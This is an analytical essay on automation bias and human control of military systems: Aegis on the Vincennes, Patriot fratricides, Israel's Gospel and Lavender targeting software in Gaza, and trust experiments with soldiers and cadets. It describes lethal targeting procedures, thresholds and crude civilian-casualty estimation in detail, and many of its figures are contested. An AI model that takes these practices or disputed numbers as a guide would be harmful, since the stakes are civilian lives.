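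The claim is well founded on altitude, because the ship's sensors recorded a climb while the crew reported a descent, but it conflicts with the official reviews on the aircraft's identity. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could tell what type of aircraft it was following, and that people still had to make that judgment. He also found that the sensors gave no clear information ruling out an F-14. The Mode III reply was consistent with an airliner, but in his view an attacker could transmit it as camouflage. Aegis did not identify the aircraft as an airliner, so the crew could not have overruled such an identification.

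"Rejected" is also too strong for much of what happened with the altitude, because it implies that someone saw a reading and set it aside. Crist concluded that the petty officer could not have been reporting from the data on his console, and the air-defence officer did not check his own console. Rogers relied on what they told him. Three other sailors supported the report of a descent, though Crowe doubted that they had all reached that view independently. A medical team suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which someone convinced of a threat misperceives information that does not fit.

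The over-trust interpretation explains some of the early mistakes. The operator assumed an IFF reply came from the aircraft he had selected, although the equipment did not guarantee that. Nobody gave enough weight to the fact that the signal did not recur or that the ship's main radar system held only a Mode III code. Crist wrote that once the F-14 label was in the system, it formed a "positive, authoritative identification". But a person had supplied that label. Later in the engagement, the officers mainly over-trusted one another, and they would have done better to trust the machine's altitude reading.

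Neither algorithm aversion nor automation bias fits the whole event. The air-defence officer did not look at his display, which resembles what Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias, except that the advice he failed to check came from his own colleagues.

It is also uncertain how much these errors mattered. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, and argued that without the F-14 label the crew would have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile" and probably acted no differently. Both men were reviewing a force for which they shared responsibility, and Crowe placed the principal blame on Iran. Still, his argument draws attention to a rule that a focus on displays can obscure, because the regional command had directed ships to label every track originating in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy".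 Crist ordered a correction after the shootdown.

According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the crew of the nearby USS Sides judged the aircraft non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired. If this secondary source is right, the available data did not make the Vincennes crew's interpretation inevitable.

### Army and Navy practice

Kahn and colleagues base their argument about organisational bias on these two systems, describing the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy as biased towards the human. For the Army, they cite the 2002 manual and the rote drills. In the Navy, several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track, and they can do it by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that IFF equipment may be malfunctioning and describes combat-systems training as "a never-ending process".

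The evidence about the Navy is weaker than the contrast with Patriot suggests. The manual appeared three years after the Vincennes incident, so it does not establish what that crew had learned. It also advises that if time is short and a contact does not return the correct IFF reply, the crew must assume it is an enemy, and a Patriot crew following that advice would have fired at the Tornado.

There is even less evidence for the role of certification. Kahn and colleagues list it among the choices that can embed bias, but they do not compare what the two services required, and the accident records contain only scattered details. Hawley criticises the Army for rushing crews through certification so that they could join the duty rotation. On the Vincennes, Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to a more senior post beside him. The officer who replaced him had qualified only through on-the-job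 training, and Crist thought the change removed a check on reports reaching the captain. The Navy's preference for human judgment depended on having capable people in each of those posts.

Differences in mission explain part of the contrast. In 2003 the Army had deployed Patriot against ballistic missiles, with no assigned role against aircraft beyond defending itself from anti-radiation missiles. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that people cannot control every step of a ballistic-missile engagement and that a large salvo would overwhelm a crew that tried. A warship in the Gulf had to distinguish fighters from airliners every day, so the Navy had more use for human judgment. But the Navy also faced very fast threats. Crowe's main reason for keeping an Aegis cruiser in the region was Iran's Silkworm missile, which could reach its target in seconds.

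The mission's need for speed helps explain why Patriot had an automatic mode, but not why the Army used worldwide missile criteria against a known Iraqi arsenal, left false alarms out of training or shortened that training after 1991. Those were organisational choices, and the RAF board, the Defense Science Board and Hawley each criticised some of them. The Army's own history is more informative than the comparison with the Navy, because the same service fielded the same weapon, first with instructions to avoid the automatic mode and later with that mode as the default. Even that comparison is imperfect, because Patriot acquired its ballistic-missile role in between.

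The accidents cannot show which service had the safer approach. Patriot units wrongly shot down two aircraft in one month, and an Aegis ship had wrongly shot down one fifteen years earlier, but there is no common measure of how many aircraft each system tracked or how many real attacks it faced. Both services also had a standing rule to treat an unidentified object as hostile, and crews had very little time to prove otherwise.

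### What the Army changed

The quickest change came from the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units. After the F/A-18 loss, it withdrew their authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Patriot did not fire again during the campaign. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such approval, so the order largely removed Patriot from combat. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction was never tested. Similar limits were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

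The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also called for repairs to the encrypted IFF mode, which had performed poorly in exercises for years, and for better links between air-defence units. The RAF's reviewing commander wanted every aircraft to check its IFF with a control authority after take-off and to have a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. Those measures would have helped the Tornado even if the Patriot crew had trusted their display just as much.

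Hawley, whom the Army asked to study the human causes of the accidents, thinks the Army's most important change was accepting that the system is not always right. The Army added oversight to engagement decisions and included incidents like those of 2003 in training. Instructors also began teaching operators to query the system for the reasons behind a track's classification.

He found the rest of the response disappointing. The Army had not substantially lengthened training, and it still moved people out of operating jobs before they became proficient. Researchers had recommended new approaches to training, a subject addressed in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006), but the Army had not adopted them. Hawley gives no error rates, so his account does not show how much safer the changes made Patriot. But he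 reports that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, particularly when a test departed from its script and operators faced situations they had not trained for.

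## Israeli target-recommendation systems in Gaza

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) began a bombing campaign in Gaza after Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023, and said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days. The intelligence officers who chose targets used two pieces of software, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) and Lavender. They worked through long lists without the time pressure of an incoming missile, whereas Patriot and Aegis crews had minutes at most to judge a single approaching track. The IDF and people who used the software disagree about how much checking the officers did.

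### What the Gospel and Lavender produce

The Gospel identifies places as targets. In a December 2024 investigation, The Washington Post described it as software built on hundreds of predictive algorithms that search intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks, and give the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military targets. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023 by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine, reports that the Gospel also recommends attacks on private homes where suspected militants live. The article quotes Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, as saying that the army had sometimes created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system generated 100 a day in the 2021 war.

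The fullest account of Lavender, the system that assesses people, is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), a later investigation for +972 and its sister publication Local Call. The investigation reports that the system rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. The software learns from records of known operatives and looks for the same traits in everyone else. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often can raise a person's rating.

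People go on the target list when their rating is above a score that someone has chosen. In a 2023 lecture about a system of this kind, an Israeli colonel who headed a military data-science centre said that his unit ranked the results and set the threshold. A third program, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked people on the list and alerted an officer when they came home.

As in NATO's targeting cycle, humans could give approval at several points, from an analyst's check of the intelligence to a commander's order to strike. According to the Post's sources, analysts had long needed at least two independent sources for each target, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate the target before it entered the IDF's target bank.

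### How a sample check became a standing permission

Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had used AI to generate targets. According to them, the army had previously attacked people in their homes only if they were senior operatives, and an officer built the case against each one individually. After 7 October, they said, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever his rank. The list of targets grew from a few dozen people to tens of thousands, most of whom the army had not routinely tracked before the war.

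At first Lavender was only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected, and judged that it had correctly identified their affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt its lists. From that point, the officers said, they effectively had to treat Lavender's output as an order. Nobody required them to find out why it had picked someone or to look at the raw intelligence.

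Staff also did fewer checks on individual names. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that they at first checked the system for mistakes, but came to rely on it because it was usually right. For suspected junior militants, they then checked only that the target was a man, reasoning that the armed groups have no women in their ranks. B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and had "zero added value" beyond his stamp of approval. One of Abraham's sources described the human role as often a "rubber stamp".

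The list kept changing. B. said that on days when too few people had a high enough rating, the army attacked people with lower ratings. Another officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later considered this a serious decision, and said that nobody at a high level made such decisions.

Checking a random sample was sensible, but the result supported much less than the army reportedly concluded from it. The sample covered people selected at one threshold, early in the war. When the army lowered the threshold, it added people who resembled known militants less closely, and the old sample could not show how many of them were militants. If the staff checked the names against the army's own intelligence, as they presumably did, an error in that intelligence could have passed both the software and the check.

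The remaining check also could reveal little about Lavender's mistakes. It would have caught a phone that a militant had given to his wife, but not one he had given to his brother, so officers would have seen few errors even if Lavender made many.

### How strong the evidence is

Four of Abraham's sources gave the figure of 37,000 people marked by Lavender, while the 20-second figure seems to come from B. alone. An officer in a targeting room can know what he did and what his superiors told him to do, but he is less able to know what other units did or whether the men who died were militants. Fortune (2024) notes that +972 shared its accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage is not independent confirmation.

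The Post drew on documents and on interviews with more than a dozen people, including former senior officers who knew about internal audits and how the systems developed. Its sources said vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. B. was describing one step for one class of target when he gave the figure of 20 seconds, and he said that an examination of collateral damage still had to follow. The Post's figures suggest that 20 seconds would probably be wrong as a norm for all targets.

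The Post's reporting also supports much of the rest of Abraham's account. The IDF had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a prediction from Lavender, and two of the Post's sources said it cut this to one at the start of the war. An intelligence officer said poorly trained soldiers sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another source said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. The disagreement over whether officers spent seconds or minutes on each target therefore matters less than it first appears, because an officer could spend three minutes and still consult nothing independent of Lavender.

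| | Abraham's sources | The Washington Post's sources | IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | Rates people from 1 to 100 | Scores how likely a person is to be a militant | Organises and cross-references existing intelligence |
| Corroboration needed | For junior targets, only that the target was male | Two items, then one, and sometimes none | An analyst's own assessment and an intelligence officer's approval |
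| Review time | About 20 seconds | Three minutes to five hours | No figure given |
| Final decision | A person approves, subject to a collateral-damage check | A commander decides | An operational commander decides |

### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF rejects the main claims. It told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. The IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It also said that analysts must independently verify each target, and that commanders assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each strike.

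In June 2024, the IDF published a longer statement, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, which describes the Gospel as a tool that suggests objects for an analyst to research (IDF, 2024). Under the IDF's standing procedures, neither the Gospel nor Lavender can be the sole basis for identifying a target. The IDF calls "completely false" the claims that these systems select targets autonomously and that it uses them to strike targets unlawfully. The 2026 update keeps this position and includes answers to common questions, which again place the decision with a human commander.

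These statements mostly describe the IDF's rules. They give no review times or rejection rates and do not mention the reported sample check, although the IDF has the records that could settle the dispute. The denial of autonomous selection also does not address the account from Abraham's sources that people approved names with very little scrutiny. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) tries to reconcile the two accounts. Both could be partly true if the rules required an independent check that some units did not carry out.

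The denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with the colonel's lecture, which described software that learned from known militants and rated other people by their similarity to them. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports unless the IDF gives access to its systems.

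More recent publications have not closed this gap. IEMed (2025) describes the Gospel and Lavender as aids for building target profiles, but it draws on the same investigative reporting. Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives*, on the 2026 campaign in Iran and Lebanon, quotes Colonel Rotem Bashi, commander of the IDF's Matzpen unit, as saying that everyone now has "the same system with the same data". Sharing a system and data should help units coordinate, but it also makes their agreement about a target weaker evidence that the target is right.

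Senior commanders may not have known when they were relying on software. The Post's sources said that intelligence reports did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, although an analyst could open the underlying information. A commander who did not know this could not adjust his trust to how accurate the software had been. One internal audit had found a language-processing tool less accurate than a human officer, and the intelligence unit had cut its Arabic specialists.

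### What a 10% error rate means for 37,000 names

If the sample result held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. The plausible range is about 2,400 to 5,000 if the sample of "several hundred" contained 300 people.

The threshold matters more. Suppose the army sampled a list of 20,000 people and found that 90% were correctly identified, then lowered the threshold and added 17,000 more, of whom only 70% were correctly identified. The longer list would contain 7,100 errors, an error rate of 19%. These numbers are invented, but B. said that the system began to pick out police and civil defence workers when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly.

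It is also unclear what the staff counted as correct. They checked "affiliation with Hamas", but Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing, so a civil defence worker on its payroll could be affiliated and still be a civilian. Another source said the training data included such workers, which would make the software more likely to select people like them. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the IDF was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

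None of these figures counts people whom the IDF wrongly struck. The list peaked at 37,000 people, and the army did not attack everyone on it. Checking the target's sex would have removed some errors, and officers passed over some houses because too many civilians lived there. Other errors arose after the listing. B. said most of Lavender's errors came from a target giving his phone to a son, a brother or another man. In such a case, the name on the list could be right but the man in the house wrong. The error rate per strike could therefore have been higher or lower than 10%.

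A focus on misidentification also leaves out most of the people at risk. Suppose the army carries out 1,000 strikes, each killing its target and five other people, and 100 of the strikes hit the wrong man. Perfect identification would prevent the 600 deaths in those 100 strikes. The other 900 strikes would still kill 4,500 people besides their targets.

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) argues that by accepting a known 10% error rate, Israel accepted that it was virtually certain to attack people it may not lawfully attack. The paper concludes that the reported practice breaches the rules on precautions, distinction and proportionality. The argument from certainty seems too broad, because any large bombing campaign will hit some wrong people, even if it uses no software. The argument from precautions is stronger because,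 if the reports are right, the army had a working procedure for catching such errors and stopped using it for junior targets.

### Bias, policy and pressure

Individual bias, commanders' choices and pressure for targets could each have produced quick approvals. Amoroso and colleagues emphasise individual bias and pressure for targets. They argue that officers tend to copy their superiors' relaxed attitude, and that an officer who overrules the system risks personal blame, while one who follows it can blame the system. These mechanisms are plausible, but Amoroso and colleagues infer them from press reports. They also combine two separate complaints. The officer who said his unit was "like a factory" worked in the division that generated targets and was quoted in an article about the Gospel, while the 20-second check concerned Lavender.

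The interviews contain some signs of automation bias. B. said that the statistical approach had "proven itself" and that he trusted it more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, though he may have been right to. But several officers knew about the 10% error rate and said that accepting it was policy. An officer who knows how often a system is wrong, and approves its output because he was ordered to, is not necessarily over-trusting it. Separating bias from obedience requires a controlled comparison, which researchers have attempted with Israeli military personnel.

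The evidence for commanders' choices is more direct. Two of Abraham's sources said that the army allowed strikes on junior militants to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. B. said that the limit fell from 15 to five after the first week, which made attacks much harder, and then rose again. Changing the limit did not require changing Lavender. The Post cites a former IDF legal adviser who put the acceptable ratio in 2014 at one civilian for a high-level militant. The IDF denies assessing strikes by category. But if the officers are right, people set these limits, and a more sceptical operator could not have lowered them. Experts whom +972 Magazine consulted also attributed the killing to concerted human decisions.

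Commanders' own judgments could still depend on crude software. One soldier told the Post about a program used to estimate civilian casualties for strikes on about 50 buildings. Analysts estimated how many people were present from the number of phones connecting to a nearby mast, then divided that by the district's usual population. If the result was 25% or less, the building got a green light and went to a commander for a decision. The method missed children without phones and phones that were switched off. A district average is also weak evidence of how many people are in one building, which might be full while its neighbours are empty.

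The IDF was under pressure to produce targets partly because it used them up so quickly. Its 15,000 targets in 35 days amount to almost 430 a day, over four times the output Kochavi had boasted of in 2021. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* explains that the IDF had created its targeting directorate to overcome an earlier shortage of targets. B. recalled superiors shouting for more targets, and the officer from the target-generating division said his unit felt judged by how many it produced. Some scholars argue that a plentiful supply of targets itself erodes restraint.

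Amoroso and colleagues call this an induced shortage of time, because commanders created it. A rough calculation supports them. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target factory early in the war. If each had spent 12 hours a day on checks, they could have spent half an hour on each of the 37,000 names in just over five days. Five hours on each name would have taken more than seven weeks. The soldiers had other work, including the Gospel's targets, so the checks would have taken longer in practice. But there was time to spend more than 20 seconds on each name, especially as the army could have attacked fewer people while it caught up on checks.

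Commanders' choices seem to best explain how much civilian harm was permitted, and pressure for targets explains the lowered thresholds. Automation bias may have made officers more comfortable with dropping checks, but these interviews cannot show how much it contributed.

### Formal delegation or drift?

If commanders gave the blanket approval that Abraham describes, they formally delegated to Lavender the decision about who counted as a junior militant, by explicitly allowing personnel to adopt its lists without examining the evidence. They did not delegate the decision to strike, since a person still considered collateral damage and approved the attack. Gaza would then be a poor example of recommendations gradually gaining an authority that nobody gave them.

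The IDF says its regulations do not permit this delegation. A wartime order might have overridden the regulations, or units might have ignored them without one, in which case Lavender would have had only de facto authority. Abraham does not name the officer who gave the approval or reproduce a written order, so it is unclear from the public evidence which happened, or whether practice differed between units.

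Some of the reported conduct looks like drift even if there was an order. The officer who added 1,200 people to the tracking system apparently did so without instructions. The Post's source said soldiers in the Gaza division skipped corroboration when the rule still required one piece of human-derived intelligence, which he attributed partly to poor training. Another source thought that halving the checks had been acceptable in wartime and that the trouble began when soldiers sometimes skipped the remaining checks too.

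## Experiments with soldiers and cadets

Experiments can separate automation bias from obedience, which the officers' accounts from Gaza could not do. Researchers can give two groups the same information about a target, tell one group it came from software and the other it came from a human analyst, and compare their decisions. They can also plant wrong advice and count how many people accept it. Several teams have run such experiments with cadets or serving personnel, and they mostly found less over-trust than legal and ethical writers assume.

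### Why changing an answer is not the same as bias

Two of the studies used the same task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an adversary's. The clues were the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person played ten rounds, with seven or ten seconds to view a partly hidden aircraft in each. In most rounds, a supposed team member then recommended an answer, and the person could keep or change their first answer.

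Respondents read that the team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. Whether the recommendation was correct was random, so the advice was right only about half the time, regardless of how well tested the adviser supposedly was.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. This was Horowitz and Kahn's main outcome, but it is a poor measure of automation bias. A decision aid is meant to help people correct wrong answers, and even a change from right to wrong can be reasonable given what the person knew at the time.

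How reasonable it is to switch to the adviser's answer depends on the person's own skill. Suppose someone believes that the adviser is right 80% of the time. There are only two possible answers, so when the person and the adviser disagree, exactly one of them is right. A person who is right 52% of the time unaided should usually switch, because the adviser will be right in about 79% of their disagreements. For a person who is right 77% of the time, that figure falls to about 54%, which gives little reason to switch. In the second study, the civilians had a practice score of 52% and the cadets 77%, so one would expect the civilians to switch more often even if neither group was biased.

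For their best-known result, Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into an index from 0 to 1. The estimated chance of someone changing their answer on an AI's advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, rose to 25%, then fell to 16% at the top. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this view, novices distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and people with a lot of knowledge are closer to calibrated trust.

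Much more data supports the rising part of the curve than the falling part. Horowitz and Kahn's published coefficients put the peak at an index score of about 0.42, but three-quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31. The 16% estimate seems to apply to a score of 1, which nobody reached. The raw switching rates peak earlier, near the average score, so it is also unclear what level of knowledge is riskiest.

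A smaller analysis in the appendix is more informative about bias because it compares switches from wrong to right answers with switches from right to wrong. Among people who had done badly during practice, about half of these switches were improvements for those with little AI background, which is what switching at random might produce. The share rose to nearly 70% for those with the most AI background. This suggests that people who know more about AI are better at telling when to follow it, although few respondents had that much background.

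### Cadets who received wrong advice

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. In rounds with advice, the cadets changed their answers 14% of the time and the civilians 23%. Elsewhere the paper gives these rates as 6.5% and 11.6%, without explaining the difference, but the cadets switched much less often by either count.

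The more useful figures come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. In those rounds, switching to agree with a wrong recommendation is a commission error.

| | Cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changes from right to wrong on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
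| Estimated error rate when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in the last row are about twice those in the row above because they leave out rounds in which the AI was right. They are also adjusted for practice scores, sex, age, AI background and attitudes to AI. After adjustment, the cadets were still less than half as likely as the civilians to follow wrong advice. The estimate for the cadets is imprecise (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) because it depends on only 20 errors.

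Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is probably much too high. The paper describes the analysis as covering rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals roughly match the number expected for all the easier rounds with AI advice. For the 236 cadets, with five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, that number is about 524, and the paper reports 516. The AI would have contradicted the cadet in only about half of those rounds.

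The AI was right in roughly 258 of the 516 rounds, and the paper counts 229 of those as rejections. If they were all real rejections, the cadets would have begun with the wrong answer in at least 89% of the rounds in which the AI was right. That would be far worse than guessing, yet the cadets were right 77% of the time in practice. Much more likely, in most of the 229 rounds the cadets had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. If so, the study provides little evidence about how often people refuse good advice.

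Even a correct count might not show aversion to algorithms in particular. The cadets changed their answers after 6.5% of AI recommendations and 6.1% of human ones, and the civilians' rates were almost as close. People who ignore a human analyst as often as a machine may simply prefer their own first answers. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish participants' distrust of the system from confidence in their own answers.

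### What might explain the cadets' result

The cadets' greater skill affects the comparison in two opposite ways. People who are good at a task have more reason to keep their answers, which would make the cadets look less prone to bias. But only someone who starts with the right answer can change it to a wrong one, so the cadets also had more chances to make this error. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, and how sure people felt under time pressure even more roughly.

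The three years between the surveys are harder to adjust for. The civilians took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. But they accept that some of the cadets' stronger AI background comes from the spread of AI tools since 2022, and civilians may also have learned from using those tools to doubt a machine's confident answers. Surveying civilians again in 2025 would have settled the question.

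The civilians also came from nine countries and the cadets from one, and the adjusted comparison does not account for nationality. The course director invited 529 cadets to take part for a small amount of course credit, and fewer than half did. Those who took part may have been more conscientious than the rest.

West Point had made "The Human and the Machine" its academic theme for 2024–25, and Defense One (2026) wrote that this and other efforts "seemed to work". Kahn and colleagues say only that training appears to help and that they cannot definitively prove it. Their regression gives this explanation little support, since people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice once the analysis controlled for which group they belonged to. Something else that cadets share, such as general military training or an incentive to take the task seriously, could explain the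 gap equally well.

The cadets changed their answers on 8.5% of recommendations from an adviser described as well tested and 4.6% of those from one described as still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to the description, but in this experiment it was unrelated to how often the adviser was right. Cadets who respond to official assurances, which the Army's Patriot crews also had, will be well calibrated only if the assurances are accurate.

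### Strike decisions by Israeli personnel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, used a task closer to approving an air strike than the survey task of identifying an aircraft. The researchers built a close replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The study was published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. The University of Haifa's description of the project, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, says that participants would assess intelligence about a target from either AI or human analysts. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer to the AI because it seemed objective, or prefer the human because of concerns about the AI's limits and about who would be accountable.

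Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. He adds that the team found no evidence of automation bias in this setting. He does not say how much more willing participants were. The paper's abstract refers to "strong evidence" of aversion, but with so many participants, even a fairly small difference can produce strong evidence.

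The gap between the groups disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Schneier (2026) reprints the abstract in *AI for Military Support*. According to a reader's comment beneath it, the second experiment showed three pieces of source data with each strike scenario. The comment also lists personal characteristics associated with more approvals, including vengefulness towards the adversary and conservative politics. If those associations are right, some of the variation in approvals had little to do with the software.

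The effect of the extra detail suggests another explanation for the aversion. Officers know roughly how a human analyst works and can assume she had reasons for her conclusion. They may lack this knowledge about a system that gives only a conclusion, but the difference matters less once they see the sources. If so, participants were reacting to missing information, which is reasonable before an air strike. Their reaction would count as algorithm aversion only if they had grounds to believe the software was at least as reliable as the analyst.

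A study's finding of no automation bias also depends on what it compares. Suppose human analysts and an AI each propose targets, and the evidence justifies striking half of each set. If participants approve 80% of the analysts' targets and 70% of the AI's, they favour the analysts but still approve too many of the AI's targets. Comparing the two sources shows which one people favour, but not how many unjustified targets they approve from either.

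This also makes it hard to tell whether the added detail helped people recognise sound recommendations or made them comfortable with unsound ones. The abstract reports "more thoughtful evaluations", which suggests the former. Explanations work as a safeguard only if they make people less likely to approve wrong targets.

The Israeli result differs from the aircraft studies, in which people followed AI and human advice about equally often. The stakes may explain this, since the preference for a human source was greatest when a strike would do the most collateral damage. The order of events may also matter, because people in the aircraft task committed to an answer before they saw any advice, which probably made them less willing to accept it from anyone. A targeting officer usually sees the software's nomination first and may never form a separate opinion.

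### Decisions that soldiers can check by looking

A third possibility is that soldiers ignore the software altogether. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) tested this with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each played a gunner operating a remote weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Civilians in the area also carried weapons, and the rules allowed the gunner to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

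The trainees watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared near the colleagues, and clicked a mouse to shoot. In some clips the stranger carried a rifle or a gun, and in others a camera or a phone. Some clips had boxes and labels like those of object-recognition software, and the researchers deliberately made some of the labels wrong. For example, shooting was correct if the stranger aimed at the colleagues, and holding fire was correct if the stranger had only a phone.

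The labels had no detectable effect on the trainees' decisions, whether the labels were right or wrong. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees were confident enough in what they could see for themselves not to rely on the labels. They point out that optimists and pessimists about military AI both assume that soldiers will pay attention to it.

The experiment could have missed a small effect. The trainees made 972 decisions in all, or about 324 with each kind of label if the clips were evenly divided. If they were wrong about one time in ten, a change of four or five percentage points in either direction would be hard to distinguish from chance. In real use, a wrong label that led to five more mistaken shootings per hundred decisions would be disastrous.

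The result fits the older finding that people supervise automation well when checking it takes only a glance. A gunner who sees a phone in someone's hand doesn't need a label to identify it. The trainees also had good reason to give the labels little weight, because the order to fire depended on hostile intent, which a label such as "rifle" does not establish, especially where civilians are armed. An officer reading a name that Lavender has rated has nothing comparable to look at, because membership of an armed group is not visible on video. The Australian experiment is therefore better evidence about gunners with a clear view than about people who approve target lists.

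### Stated trust and actual use

Attitude surveys cover more senior officers, who are likely to decide how a force uses these systems. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them between 36 and 55 years old. The survey used a conjoint design, which randomly varies the features of scenarios to estimate how much each feature matters. Each officer read nine scenarios in which the US Army used a new AI technology in a large war, and rated their trust in the technology on a five-point scale.

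Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the moderately precise ones. Officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more if it was subject to international regulation. They distrusted full autonomy. He takes these results as evidence against the claim that military personnel defer to machines uncritically.

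The officers' priorities look sensible, but the effects are modest. One step on the original five-point scale equals 0.25, so raising precision from moderate to maximum changed the average officer's answer by less than half a step. The officers also learned from the survey how precise each system was, which they may not know in war.

Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that American officers can approve technologies they do not trust, and called this a serious problem. They might do so because a rival has the technology, their superiors want it, or they expect someone else to check its output. Officers at a headquarters could therefore express healthy scepticism in a questionnaire even though their procedures give the software far more weight than it deserves.

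### First encounters and months of use

Shereshevsky criticizes legal and ethical writers for repeating the claim of automation bias until it resembles conventional wisdom, often without evidence from targeting. The criticism is fair with regard to targeting experiments, but the cockpit and monitoring experiments and the training and staffing of Patriot crews also support the claim. The people in those cases had come to depend on a system, whereas the new experiments mostly record how people respond to a system that is new to them.

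Half of the West Point cadets finished the whole survey, including the questions about AI, within 12 minutes, and a typical cadet received AI advice only four or five times. The Australian trainees watched only about four minutes of video. The kind of complacency that Parasuraman and colleagues reported in 1993 took about 20 minutes to appear, so a 12-minute survey would have ended too soon to detect it.

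The cadets and the Australian trainees also lacked two of the conditions in which complacency had developed. They had only one task at a time, and the cadets' adviser was wrong about half the time, so it never had a long record of success. A cadet on round six is in a very different position from a staff officer who has approved 2,000 recommendations without hearing of a mistake.

Experience with a system does not necessarily increase trust in it, because seeing it make mistakes can produce algorithm aversion instead. Whether trust rises or falls probably depends on whether users find out about the errors. An analyst whose software mislabels a bus will often discover the error in the next image, but an officer who approves a strike on the wrong man may never learn of the mistake, because the file still describes him as a militant. Trust in target recommendations therefore seems more likely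 to grow than shrink with use, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

As in the older experiments, no lives were at stake. The Israeli participants' greater caution over collateral damage may be a sign that people would check more carefully if the stakes were real, but these participants were reacting to imagined casualties. Another reader of Schneier's post wondered whether the Israeli personnel behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them. That seems plausible, particularly if they had followed the controversy over Lavender and wanted to appear careful.

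Participants were also free to refuse the advice. No commander had told them that the software was right 90% of the time, and no superior was demanding more targets. Kahn and colleagues accept that procedures could still instruct personnel to trust an algorithm too much, and suggest testing the effect of such procedures with teams in a laboratory.

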